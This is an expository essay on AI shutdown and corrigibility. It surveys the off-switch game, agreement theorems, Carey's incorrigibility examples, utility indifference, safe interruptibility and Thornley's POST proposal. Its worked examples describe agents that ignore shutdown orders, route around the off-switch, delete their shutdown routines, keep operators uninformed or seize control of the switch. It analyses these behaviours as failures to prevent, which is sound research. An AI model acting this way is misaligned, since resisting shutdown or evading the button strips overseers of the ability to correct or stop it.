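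Now she presses the switch. If the fault were 3, the assistant would learn from the press that the fault isn't 4, realise that its repair had failed, and shut down. Since the fault is 1, the assistant learns nothing new and says it still expects to do better by staying on. From that reply, she learns that the fault is 1 or 2. She raises her own estimate to 1 and withdraws the order.

Under the theorem, an honest exchange between the operator and the agent can't end in a known disagreement, but the operator's view won't necessarily prevail. Here the agent had the decisive evidence, and it got its way by objecting, with the switch still working. Disabling the switch would have gained it nothing extra in this case, and the operator would have lost the chance to stop it if the fault had been 3.

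Such an exchange doesn't have to be long. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* shows that the number of messages two people need to reach approximate agreement depends on how closely and how reliably they want to agree, not on how much each of them knows.

A principle of Samet's gives a more direct reason to follow the operator. *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem* (Tarbush, 2011) explains that if you know another person is better informed than you are, whatever your own information is, and you know what she does, you should do the same. An agent that knows its operator has all its evidence and more should therefore shut down when she would shut it down. Her having the evidence isn't enough unless the agent knows she has it. When Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can defer without loss after particular observations, they require it to know that the operator knows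 what it has observed.

### Where the agreement argument can fail

The argument assumes that the agent and the operator are estimating the same quantity, but the coffee robot and its owner could agree about every fact and still want different things. *The Off-Switch Game* makes the same assumption, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to pursue a human's utility is a difficult open problem.

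A common prior is also a strong assumption. Aumann mentions John Harsanyi's argument that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. But Aumann adds that his own theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do disagree. An operator might press the off-switch because she is pessimistic about software repairs in general. The agent could know this, and know that she has no further evidence, and see no reason to change its forecast.

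Aaronson describes a reply by Cowen and Hanson, who argue that being born as yourself and not as somebody else is one more fact you learned, and that your prior should therefore allow for having been the other person. This is contentious for people, but it has some appeal for an AI, whose starting beliefs depend on how people trained it. An agent that thinks training may have made it too optimistic has a reason to take a pessimistic operator seriously, even if she has no new facts.

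Both sides must also reason well and trust each other to do so. Aumann suggests that people keep disagreeing because they suspect each other of systematic bias, and he reports the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may ignore unpleasant information. An agent and its operator could suspect each other of such bias.

Two people can share a prior, update correctly on true information, and still knowingly disagree. Lederman constructs such cases in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* by dropping one of four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem doesn't list. For the proof to work, it must be common knowledge which prior the two share, that both update by the rules of probability, that whoever knows something knows that they know it, and that neither has taken in anything false. An agent that wrongly thinks its operator might have misread a report could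 end up in such a disagreement.

The operator may also decide from her own observations alone, ignoring the fact that the agent chose to ask her. Garber and colleagues study this case, citing experiments in which people who can't coordinate beforehand tend to think only one or two steps ahead about each other. In the example with four faults, such an operator would learn nothing from the assistant's objection and would go ahead with the shutdown. Garber and colleagues also show that giving her better information can lower the payoff she shares with the agent. The agent may then have an incentive to keep her less informed, which would undermine the condition that she knows more than it does.

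In the blog post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson tells a reader that two people can certainly try to reach agreement this way, then asks how often they would meet the conditions in practice. An operator and an AI system probably wouldn't meet them often. A weaker conclusion holds even without the theorem. If the agent thinks it at all likely that the operator pressed the off-switch because of evidence it lacks, her press should lower its forecast, and the 21% calculation shows how good her evidence must be for it to obey.

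### "She underrates how much I have improved"

The agent might accept that the operator has considered its future performance but argue that she has underestimated it. She saw it lose money this morning, and people are slow to trust a machine that has just failed. The strength of this argument depends on what else she knows.

If the operator has no special information about the future, a small bias is enough to make ignoring her worthwhile. In the illustration where U2 is 8, suppose she thinks it is only 6. She then presses the off-switch whenever U1 is below −6. U1 averages −8 in those cases, so continuing after a press is worth exactly −8 + 8 = 0. If she thinks U2 is any lower than 6, an agent that can't pause does better to ignore her.

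The reply is much weaker against an operator who can tell a good future from a bad one. Suppose she can see whether U2 is 12 or −28 but values both futures 10 units too low, at 2 and −38. She still presses the off-switch in exactly the same cases as an unbiased operator, because her bias changes her decision only if it is greater than 12. To justify staying on, the agent has to claim that she often mistakes good futures for bad ones, which can be checked against her past decisions.

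The agent also has to treat her approval and disapproval consistently. Its estimate before she decides must equal the average of its estimates afterwards, weighted by how likely each decision is. With an error rate of 10%, the estimate rises from 8 to about 11.5 if she leaves the agent on, which happens 82% of the time. It has to fall to −8 if she presses the off-switch, since 0.82 × 11.5 − 0.18 × 8 is about 8. An agent that expects to dismiss every press as prejudice should therefore not grow more confident when she leaves it on.

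An agent whose repair has failed can give this reply as easily as one whose repair has worked. Evidence, such as a trial run on old orders, would distinguish the two, and the agent can show it to the operator before she decides. If she has seen the trial and still presses the off-switch, the agent can no longer say that she doesn't know about its improvement. It has to say that she misjudged the trial, and tests have found overconfidence in AI systems, which is a reason to doubt its word rather than hers.

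A more troublesome reply is that the press will help the agent improve. The operator has warned it that its future may be bad, so it can stay on and be more careful. With e at 10%, the agent puts the chance of the bad future at 50% after a press. If being careful would cut the loss from 28 to 14, staying on would be worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 14 = −1, and the agent should still shut down. If it would cut the loss to 10, staying on would be worth 1, so the agent should stay on.

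Yudkowsky raises the general problem in his Arbital article. He asks why an agent wouldn't respond to any observation meant to make it distrust itself, such as people walking towards the shutdown button, by updating on it and then trusting its updated beliefs. The designer wants the agent to conclude that its judgement will still be worse than people's after it has learned everything it can, including that they want it off. Yudkowsky thought this might need a new idea about how an agent could believe in its own flaws.

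The operator can answer part of this by considering what the agent would do after hearing her. If she thought a warning would be enough, she could tell it to wait. If she considers that option and still orders a shutdown, her order already accounts for the agent being more careful after a warning. But she then has to predict how the agent will behave once it has taken her opinion into account, which is harder than judging its present plan, and the agent has to believe that she can make that prediction.

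### When the firm can repair or replace the assistant

All these calculations value shutdown at 0, but an operator often shuts a system down in order to repair or replace it. In the game that Garber and colleagues analyse, shutdown can have a different value in each situation. Let S be the total value that the operator gets after a shutdown, from a repaired system, a replacement or people doing the work themselves. An agent that can pause then gains by resisting only if

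E[U2 | press] > E[S | press] + c

where c is again what the agent loses by resisting, and there is no discounting.

The stock-ordering assistant would gain little by resisting a brief repair, like the overnight check described earlier. If a new version would make 70, the assistant should shut down even if its own forecast of 50 is correct. The operator may know about the new version when the assistant doesn't, so her pressing the off-switch can be a good reason to shut down even though it gives no information about the assistant's own prospects.

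The value of a repair also affects how reliable the operator has to be. In the example where U2 is 12 or −28, if shutdown is worth nothing, the agent should obey the operator when her error rate is below 21%. If a repair makes shutdown worth 5, the limit rises to about 34%. If it makes shutdown worth 8, which is what the agent expects from staying on, the limit rises to 50%.

This helps only if the agent cares about the work and doesn't mind who does it. An agent with a fixed and mistaken goal would see little value in a repair that gave it a different goal. Yudkowsky notes that uncertainty about goals doesn't remove the difficulty, because an agent may also resist a change to the rule it uses to learn its goals.

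Designers could also make shutdown too attractive. Thorstad sets out a theorem of Thornley's that an agent will reliably cause its shutdown button to be pressed if it expects more from being shut down than from continuing to run. If an agent thought that being shut down for repair was worth 9 and continuing to run was worth 8, and it learned nothing from its operator's decisions, it would press the button itself. It would be indifferent only if the two values were equal.

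An informed operator lets designers choose from a wider range of values for shutdown. With an error rate of 10%, the agent's estimate of U2 is −8 after a press and about 11.5 if she leaves it on. If shutdown is worth anything between those two figures, the agent does best to let her decide. It obeys her press because shutting down is then better than a future worth −8. It doesn't cause a press itself, because it would give up a future worth about 11.5 whenever she would have left it on, and a press it arranged would give it no information about U2. As her error rate approaches 50%, the range shrinks towards the single value of 8.

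### An operator who expects resistance

The operator can also learn from the agent's forecast. If she sees that the agent will have a reason to resist her later, she can switch it off now.

Suppose the agent can't interfere with its switch today but will be able to tomorrow, when the operator will have better evidence about the agent's future but still err 25% of the time. The agent puts the chance of the bad future at 10%, and the operator puts it at 40%. If the agent would ignore her tomorrow, she values leaving it on at 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 28 = −4, so she shuts it down now. If it would obey her tomorrow, she values leaving it on at 0.6 × 0.75 × 12 − 0.4 × 0.25 × 28 = 2.6, so she lets it run.

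By the agent's own estimate, obeying tomorrow is worth 7.4 and resisting would be worth 8. But the operator won't let the agent run if she knows it would resist, so its choice is between 7.4 and 0, and it does better if she can count on it to obey. If she presses the off-switch tomorrow, though, the agent will put its later value at 2 and prefer to stay on, and it will already have benefited from her trust. It therefore needs some way to commit itself today to obeying an order that it may want to ignore tomorrow.

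*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) studies the same kind of standoff over an unlimited number of steps. The agent earns a reward at every step, and at each step there is a fixed chance that people will shut it down permanently. It can take control of its switch at any time by accepting a one-time penalty, and the attempt always succeeds. Saklakov argues that if the agent would be no worse off overall by taking control, and both sides know this, there is no stable peace, because a rational operator will shut it down first. If the agent would be worse off, both sides can do well by leaving each other alone.

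An operator who presses the off-switch earlier out of fear can give the agent more reason to take control. Suppose the reward is 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, the chance of shutdown is 1% per step, and taking control carries a penalty of 50. Leaving the switch alone is worth about 50 to the agent and taking control is worth 49, so it leaves the switch alone. If the operator becomes nervous and the chance of shutdown rises to 2%, leaving the switch alone is worth only about 34. Taking control is still worth 49, so the agent now prefers it, and the operator's fear is justified. Saklakov notes that the agent's incentive could rise in this way, although the model holds that incentive fixed.

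Saklakov's agent treats shutdown as a random event with a fixed probability, like the power cut in the earlier example. It cares only about its own reward, so it would learn nothing useful from the operator's reasons for shutting it down. An agent that expects the operator to press the off-switch only on good evidence has less reason to resist her pressing it more often, provided it thinks her evidence has improved and she hasn't just become more nervous. Before she runs an agent, the operator has to judge whether it will take her reasons into account. Saklakov cites results showing that computing an agent's best policy is intractable in general, so the operator may have to rely mostly on how the agent has behaved so far.

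## When the agent's model of human values is wrong

An operator's reasons can persuade an agent only if the agent understands them. When she presses the off-switch, the agent interprets her action using a model of what people might want and how their wishes affect what they do. In the examples so far, that model was right, or evidence could correct it. A misspecified model excludes the truth, so no evidence can lead the agent to it. The agent can then reason correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about why the operator pressed the switch. The fault she wants to stop may also cause this misreading.

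### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which this happens. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) The agent can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. As before, θ stands for what the operator wants, and it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The operator knows which, but the agent doesn't. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers got a sign wrong, in which case the agent values the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The agent never considers that its formula might be wrong.

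| Value of θ | True value of the risky action | Value by the faulty formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | −50 | 54 |

An agent with the right formula initially expects −24 from the risky action, so it takes that action only if the operator recommends it. An agent with the faulty formula values the risky action at 2 or 54, both higher than 1, so it takes that action whatever she recommends. She loses 50 in the 5% of games where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to the average. The other 95% of games can add at most 1.45, so the game is worth −1.05 at best.

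Carey then adds an off-switch. The operator can order a shutdown, which is worth 0, after the agent starts the risky action but before the action has any effect. The faulty agent ignores the order because its formula gives continuing a value of at least 2.

The agent learns nothing about θ from the shutdown order. It assumes that the operator gives the best order except for rare mistakes, and by its formula a shutdown order is a mistake whether θ is 0 or 1, so it considers the order equally likely in both cases. It treats the order as a random mistake, although the operator gave it because she was about to lose 50.

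Next, Carey hard-codes the shutdown, so the agent stops when the operator orders it to, whatever it has calculated. The operator can now recommend the safe action every time and order a shutdown if the agent takes the risky one. A correct agent follows her recommendation, which is worth 1, while a faulty agent starts the risky action and shuts down, which is worth 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can do better by letting the risky action go ahead whenever θ is 0. That raises the average to 1.45, because the switch now prevents the whole loss of 2.5.

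The result depends partly on Carey's choice of numbers. If the chance of a sign error were below 5.9%, the game would have a positive value even without a switch. The hard-coded switch would still add value because it prevents a loss of 50 whenever the formula is faulty and θ is 1.

### A way round the button

The hard-coded switch stops helping if the agent can avoid the point where the operator can use it. Carey adds a third action that leads to the same payoff as the risky one by a route with no button. The faulty agent expects an average of 28 from finishing, and it knows that the operator sometimes orders a shutdown by mistake. If it put the chance of such a mistake at 1%, avoiding the button would be worth 0.28 to it. This gain is small, but nothing in the agent's calculation counts against the detour, so the agent takes it and the operator again faces an expected loss of 2.5.

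Designers could offer the agent a reward for shutting down. With a reward of 100, both the faulty agent and the correct one shut down, and the game is worth 0. Designers could instead match the reward to what the agent would expect from staying on, an approach called utility indifference. In Carey's simple version, the agent accepts the shutdown if it would lose 0.01 by taking the detour, and takes the detour if it would gain 0.01, perhaps by reusing the button's parts.

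Theorem 1 of "The Off-Switch Game" assumes that the agent's beliefs about the operator's utility are correct, so it doesn't apply to these games. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button for when everything else has failed, including those beliefs, so the button should depend on as little of the system as possible. Carey proposes a small module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for programmers to verify. The agent should have no incentive to damage or ignore this module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if its reward function or prior is wrong. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Carey worked, similarly calls for "additional lines of defense" even when a system learns its utility function, in *New paper*, its announcement of the work.

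### What the model leaves out

Testing might catch a sign error, but a model that omits something people care about is harder to notice. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied an agent that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The agent scores each action by measurable features, such as speed or noise, and uses the orders to estimate how much weight the operator gives each one.

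If its model of the operator's values is right, this agent does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the operator makes mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the operator. But when Milli and colleagues left important features out of the model, the agent obeyed less than it should have, and in some cases it would have served the operator better by always obeying. Adding irrelevant features made it more obedient.

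In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell explained that an agent eventually dismisses irrelevant features in its model as noise. If the model is missing important features, the agent can end up "confidently wrong" and may disobey even the first order.

Milli and colleagues prove that such an agent follows an order only if some set of weights would make it the best one. Suppose a thermostat can make a room warmer, make it cooler or leave it alone, and its model assumes only that people prefer either more heat or less. "Warmer" is the best order if they prefer more, and "cooler" is the best if they prefer less, but "leave it alone" is never the best. An operator might have a good reason to give that order, such as an engineer repairing the boiler, but the model can't represent this reason, so the thermostat won't obey. An agent's model may also be unable to represent the reason for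 an order to shut down.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend richer models and approximations that err on the side of obedience. They also suggest a test in which the agent follows every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the model predicts them badly, the agent defers from then on.

Carey shows how an agent could pass this test and still be dangerous. Suppose its model treats two actions as one, and it always carries out the worse one. During the trial, the operator repeatedly orders the better action. The agent sees her choose the combined action every time, just as it predicted, so it concludes that its model is accurate and starts acting on its own. It then chooses the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the agent will never shut down on its own.

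Filan asked Hadfield-Menell whether an agent could tell an irrational operator from one who knows about something the agent's model omits. Hadfield-Menell replied that in at least some cases it can't. A pattern of activity in someone's brain might reliably predict what she does next. The pattern could be the anticipation of ice cream, which she wants, or the trigger for a tic, which she wants to be rid of. Observing her can show that the pattern causes the behaviour, but not whether she values the result. The agent needs some assumption about how behaviour relates to values, and it uses the same assumption to interpret a press of the off-switch.

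### When there is nothing left to learn

Yudkowsky's Arbital article follows an uncertain agent to the point where it has gathered all the evidence it can. At that point it is a fully updated agent, though it need not be certain of anything. In the earlier example with goals B and C, it might still think each has a 50% chance of being right. Since it can't settle the question, it averages over what remains:

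U = P(B) × U_B + P(C) × U_C

The agent now acts as if U were a fixed utility function, just as the robot made paperclips because its average estimate of θ was 0.6, regardless of any remaining doubts. Pressing the off-switch no longer changes the agent's plans, because it has already learned what it can from people's behaviour, including how they use off-switches.

If U is close to what people want, this is a good outcome. If it isn't, the agent has the same reason to resist shutdown as the coffee robot. It may resist even before it has finished learning if it can foresee reaching this point. Yudkowsky thought the final U would probably be very far from human values for any learning rule that researchers knew how to write down in 2017.

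In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Scott Alexander describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but doesn't know which colour that is. People try to shut it down, pointing out that they know their favourite colour and it doesn't. It asks them for the colour, they answer "red", and it goes ahead with red paperclips. The AI is uncertain only about the colour, so no answer they could give would make it doubt its goal of making paperclips.

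### Keeping the answer out of reach

An agent that expects people to pursue the right goal can learn that goal by watching them, so designers can't make its uncertainty permanent. If people would instead do the same thing whichever goal was right, the agent could learn nothing from their behaviour, but they would have to be following some compromise between B and C. In the earlier illustration, people achieved 60 where the agent could achieve 100, and the agent could get 55 from a compromise. If people are also 60% as effective at compromises, theirs is worth 33, so the agent does better by staying on and carrying out its own.

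Designers could also make the agent uncertain about something unrelated to human behaviour. The agent would then have no reason to think people could help, so it would again average over the possibilities and act on the result.

### Expecting to be wrong

Ideally, pressing the off-switch would convince the agent that its judgement will still be wrong after it has taken the press into account. But, as Yudkowsky pointed out, an agent trusts its updated beliefs. If it learns that its final estimate of a plan's value will be 10 units too high, it can subtract 10 and rely on the corrected figure. If it knows only that the estimate will be wrong, and not in which direction, it can average over the possible errors. Either way, it uses the warning to improve its estimate, then acts on that estimate. To make the agent shut down, the warning has to lower the agent's estimate of every plan it might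 choose afterwards.

The agent in Neth's argument has a reason to distrust its later decisions, because it suspects that it will update incorrectly. But its doubt is about whether it will calculate properly. The faulty agent in Carey's game correctly applies the wrong formula, so checking its arithmetic would only reassure it.

Yudkowsky compares the belief that designers want the agent to hold to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and you will die if you choose the wrong city. Death, an excellent predictor, tells you that whichever city you choose will be the wrong one. Any decision you make is therefore evidence that you should have made the other, even if you change your mind. Similarly, the agent would have to treat whatever it concludes as evidence that the conclusion is wrong, unless it concludes that it should shut down. Decision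 theories give different answers to the puzzle, and Yudkowsky isn't sure that any of them leads to reasoning that designers could use.

### The replies from Russell's group

Alexander published replies from Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (the "CHAI" of the title), along with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell objects that the paperclip example starts from an absurd prior, in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has a probability of zero. He argues that an assistance game should start from a weak prior, which spreads probability widely, and converge gradually. He expects the agent to act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing as long as it can learn more. He says absolute certainty about something false "should never happen".

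In Carey's game, a little doubt can be enough to make the faulty agent obey a shutdown order. Suppose the agent allows a 1% chance that its sign is wrong, and knows that each of the operator's orders has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. Suppose also that the sign is in fact wrong and θ is 1. The operator first recommends the safe action. The agent raises its probability for this disastrous combination from 0.5% to about 33%, but still values the risky action at about 2, so it begins that action. The operator then orders a shutdown. The probability rises to 98%, the value of continuing falls to about −48, and the agent shuts down.

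If the agent had begun with a doubt of only one in 10,000, it would have ignored both orders. With no doubt at all, it would ignore any number of orders, because evidence can't raise a probability of zero. *The Veto Variable* likewise argues for deference only by agents whose uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that things they consider 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

The agent's uncertainty also has to cover whatever its model actually gets wrong. Carey argues that designers would have to make the agent uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so they would have to use approximations, which could contain errors. Hadfield-Menell partly agreed in the 2021 interview, saying that the inference methods of the time couldn't track the uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need. He described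 assistance games mainly as a tool for analysis, and did not claim that building current systems this way would by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

One way to widen the agent's uncertainty is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell developed with Milli and others. The agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence about what they want, and trusts it only in the kinds of situation they had in mind. In their example, designers test a robot among dirt paths, grass and pots of gold, but the robot later meets lava. The designers had no reason to get the reward for lava right, because the tests contained none, so the robot considers many possible values for it. An agent that maximises the average reward across those values might still drive through the lava, since it could turn out to be good, but a cautious agent goes round it.

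This method can cover hazards that nobody listed in advance, which supports Russell's case for broad uncertainty. But it works only if the robot can tell lava from dirt. If the robot's model treats them as the same, like the two actions in Carey's example, the robot won't detect that the lava is new.

Russell's next reply allows for some error. Suppose the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one close enough that maximising it gives them at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had. They would probably still do far better than without the AI. This is right if designers can get that close in results, but a small error in the code can cause a large loss. Carey's faulty formula differs from the correct one by a single sign and gives the operator −50 when she could have had 1.

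Yudkowsky replies that an agent stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects the average of its remaining possibilities would then be far from human values, for any rule people currently know how to state. He accepts Russell's point that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than a full description of them, so looking for such a rule is progress. But if the rule contains a mistake, the resulting agent won't let anyone correct the mistake.

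Alexander concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that evidence can't correct. If it could, Yudkowsky's replies would succeed; otherwise, Russell's would. Their exchange doesn't show how likely such an error is, but Carey's argument for a separate switch can work even if the error is unlikely, as long as the risk is worth guarding against.

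### Whether a fully updated agent needs a switch

Filan suggested to Hadfield-Menell that an agent would eventually learn all it could from human behaviour and then stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell answered that this needn't happen if people's preferences keep changing, because there would always be more to learn. He added that the agent wouldn't need an off-switch if its designers had set up the learning correctly and it had truly resolved its uncertainty.

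This seems right for an agent that also knows every relevant fact its operator knows. The harder problem is that an agent with a wrong model can be just as confident as one with a correct model, and both will dismiss orders they consider mistaken. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave imagines an AI convinced that you love vanilla ice cream. When you ask for chocolate, it decides you have a bias against admitting your plain tastes. An AI that had correctly learned that you love vanilla might respond the same way.

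### Whether the failures would be mild

Freedman and Gleave found that the disobedient agents in their 100-round game usually paused and looked for more information. Russell makes a related point about Yudkowsky's example, in which the agent resists shutdown to keep observing. He asks what the problem is if observing is guaranteed to be harmless. If that isn't guaranteed, because the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the agent can't be sure that people would let it continue, so it has a reason to ask them.

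Both replies are reasonable while the agent still expects to learn something useful from people. Yudkowsky is concerned about what it does afterwards, when it stops observing and acts on its conclusions. By then it may have made itself harder to switch off. Freedman and Gleave don't claim that every failure would be mild. In the comments on their post, one of them explains that their suggestion covers only some kinds of disobedience, and that they don't know how common those kinds are.

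An agent waits only if what it learns could change its decision. The faulty agent in Carey's game prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1, so it gains nothing by waiting to learn θ. It acts at once, even when that loses the operator 50.

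## Designs that obey the button whatever the press says

Carey's hard-coded switch stops an agent without changing its beliefs, but the agent still has a reason to look for a way around it. Other designs try to remove that reason by changing the agent's goals or how it learns, so that it accepts a press even if the press gives it no information. Each has to address the later value that gave the stock-ordering assistant a reason to stay on, which was 50 units if it kept running and nothing if it shut down.

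### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference in 2010. The agent gets two utility functions. U_X rewards its normal work and applies if nobody presses the button, while U_Y rewards a safe shutdown and applies if somebody does. Simply joining the two isn't enough. If the assistant expects 50 from the first and 0 from the second, it will try to prevent a press, and if the figures are the other way round, it will try to cause one. As Arbital's *Utility indifference* explains, Armstrong therefore added an offset to U_Y:

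θ = max E[U_X | a] − max E[U_Y | a]

Each maximum is the expected utility of the best available action a. For the assistant, θ is 50 − 0 = 50, so a press is worth 0 + 50 = 50, the same as no press. The later value is the same on both sides, so it cancels out.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write a similar rule as an algorithm. Let N be the agent's utility from its normal task and S its utility from shutting down. With the compensation included, the expected utility of a plan is

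P(no press) × E[N | no press] + P(press) × (E[S | press] + E[N | no press] − E[S | press])

which simplifies to E[N | no press]. (The last line of their printed algorithm has N where S seems to belong.) The agent therefore plans as if nobody will ever press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a result of Armstrong's that indifference is in a certain sense equivalent to ignorance, meaning an agent that behaves as if shutdown were certain not to happen.

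Such an agent has no reason to fight the button, but also no reason to keep it working. Suppose the assistant can free some memory by deleting its shutdown routine, which raises the value of its normal work from 50 to 51. If somebody then pressed the button, the assistant would stop halfway through a payment and lose the firm 100. The offset becomes 51 − (−100) = 151, so a press is now worth −100 + 151 = 51, and the assistant deletes the routine. Arbital credits this objection to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein and traces it to the minus sign in front of U_Y, which makes the offset larger the worse a shutdown would go. For the same reason, the agent may build helper programs that have no off-switch.

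The agent can also use the button to make its plans look better. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 20 and has a 1% chance of paying 1,000, so buying it loses 10 on average. The agent buys it and arranges for somebody to press the button if it loses. If nobody presses, the ticket has won, so E[N | no press] rises by 980. The agent accepts a 99% chance of being switched off because it counts only the 1% of cases in which nobody presses. Arbital describes this trick for a related design that gives the two utility functions fixed weights of 75% and 25%. An agent with that design would act as though it could give the ticket a 75% chance of winning.

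*Corrigibility Transformation* mentions a further problem. The agent's own forecast determines its compensation, so the agent could gain by making itself believe, just before shutdown, that its future would be very good.

### Planning for both positions of the button

Jessica Taylor suggested a repair in 2016, which Carey and Everitt call causal indifference. The agent chooses the plan that maximises

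E[N | do(no press)] + E[S | do(press)]

The word "do" means something outside the agent's control sets the button. The agent imagines one world where the button stays up and another where it goes down, and it needs a plan that works in both. The assistant scores 51 − 100 = −49 if it deletes its shutdown routine and 50 + 0 = 50 if it keeps it. The lottery trick fails too, because the agent can no longer make the press depend on the ticket.

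Carey and Everitt prove that this agent obeys shutdown orders properly under two main conditions: it must have some way to obey, and its indifference must be enough to keep the operator vigilant and make shutdown safe. A vigilant operator orders a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse. The second condition is demanding because nothing in the formula gives the agent a reason to keep her informed. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time people spend with it. It might leave the button alone but still talk people out of wanting to press it, as a by-product of holding their attention.

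Carey and Everitt also propose a direct solution: let the agent maximise any reward subject to three constraints. It must shut down whenever the operator asks, it must ensure that she is vigilant, and shutting it down must do no harm on average. Without the last constraint, the assistant could become the only one who knew the firm's passwords, and even a vigilant operator might never dare to switch it off. But vigilance and harm both depend on what the operator really values. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that designers who could write that down could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need of a button.

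### Keeping interruptions out of what the agent learns

An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid actions that lead to interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to prevent this in 2016. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates their definition of safe interruptibility. While somebody holds the button down, the agent follows an interruption policy, such as standing still, with some probability, and otherwise follows its own policy. The probability starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1, so that it eventually responds every time. The agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions.

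Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ × Q(s′, a′), the value of the action the agent actually took there.

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short route through a doorway, where its operator stops it half the time. The route is worth 10 if she lets it pass and 0 if she stops it, and a detour is worth 7. With no discounting, a Q-learning robot always assumes that it will take the best action next, so it values the doorway at 10 and keeps using it. A Sarsa robot includes the interruptions in its average, so it values the doorway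 at 5 and learns to take the detour, where she can't stop it. According to Arbital, a small change fixes this by having the Sarsa robot update its estimate after an interruption as if it had taken the best action.

In both cases the robot's estimate of later value leaves out the chance of interruption, much as in utility indifference. It also leaves out anything the robot could have learned from being interrupted. If the operator stops the robot because people are working beyond the doorway, it still values that route at 10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call Orseau and Armstrong's work complementary to their own. They study when an agent's best policy lets a person turn it off, while Orseau and Armstrong study when turning it off leaves its learning undisturbed.

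*The Veto Variable* points out that the guarantee applies only to particular algorithms and only in the limit. Arbital notes that the agent also can't reflect on itself or change its own code, and *Corrigibility Transformation* adds that the agent and the shutdown signal must both lie outside the world the agent represents. The stock-ordering assistant wouldn't qualify, because it knows that it has an off-switch and can work out what happens if somebody uses it.

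### Agents with no preference about how long they run

Thornley's patience theorem assumes that an agent can compare every pair of histories. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes dropping this assumption. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but has no preference between any two of different lengths.

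Here, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. Lacking a preference differs from giving X and Y equal utility. You might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still do so after somebody adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though you would always choose mint with chips over plain mint. If pistachio and mint had equal utility, adding the chips would make you always choose the mint. In the same way, improving a long trajectory doesn't make the agent prefer it to a short one.

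An agent rarely gets to choose its exact length of life, so Thornley needs a rule for uncertain cases. He proves that POST and some further conditions imply one that he calls Neutrality+. If X and Y could both lead to the same lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the agent's life has length l, and the sum covers every possible length. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Without those probabilities, the agent gains nothing by changing how long it is likely to run.

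Suppose blocking the button loses 1 unit now, and an agent that survives to the second day earns 2 more.

| Choice | Value if it stops after day 1 | Value if it stops after day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 1 | 3 |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 |

Suppose leaving the button alone is worth 1 if the agent is shut down early and 3 if it isn't, while blocking the button is worth 0 and 2. The chance of an early shutdown is 90% if the agent leaves the button alone and 10% if it blocks it. An ordinary agent values leaving it alone at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 and blocking it at 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so it blocks the button. An agent that follows Neutrality+ doesn't weight the outcomes by these chances. It compares 1 + 3 with 0 + 2 and leaves the button alone. It still cares about what it achieves on the second day, but it won't give anything up to make a second day more likely.

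The proposal works even if the agent's other goals are bad. Thornley's example is an agent that wants only paperclips and still allows shutdown. He presents it as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to align the agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He argues that POST should be easier to train than either, because it is simple and doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

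### Training agents to vary their length of life

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents this way in small grids where they collected coins. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. An agent went through the same grid 32 times, with no memory of earlier runs, and its reward for a coin of value c was

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

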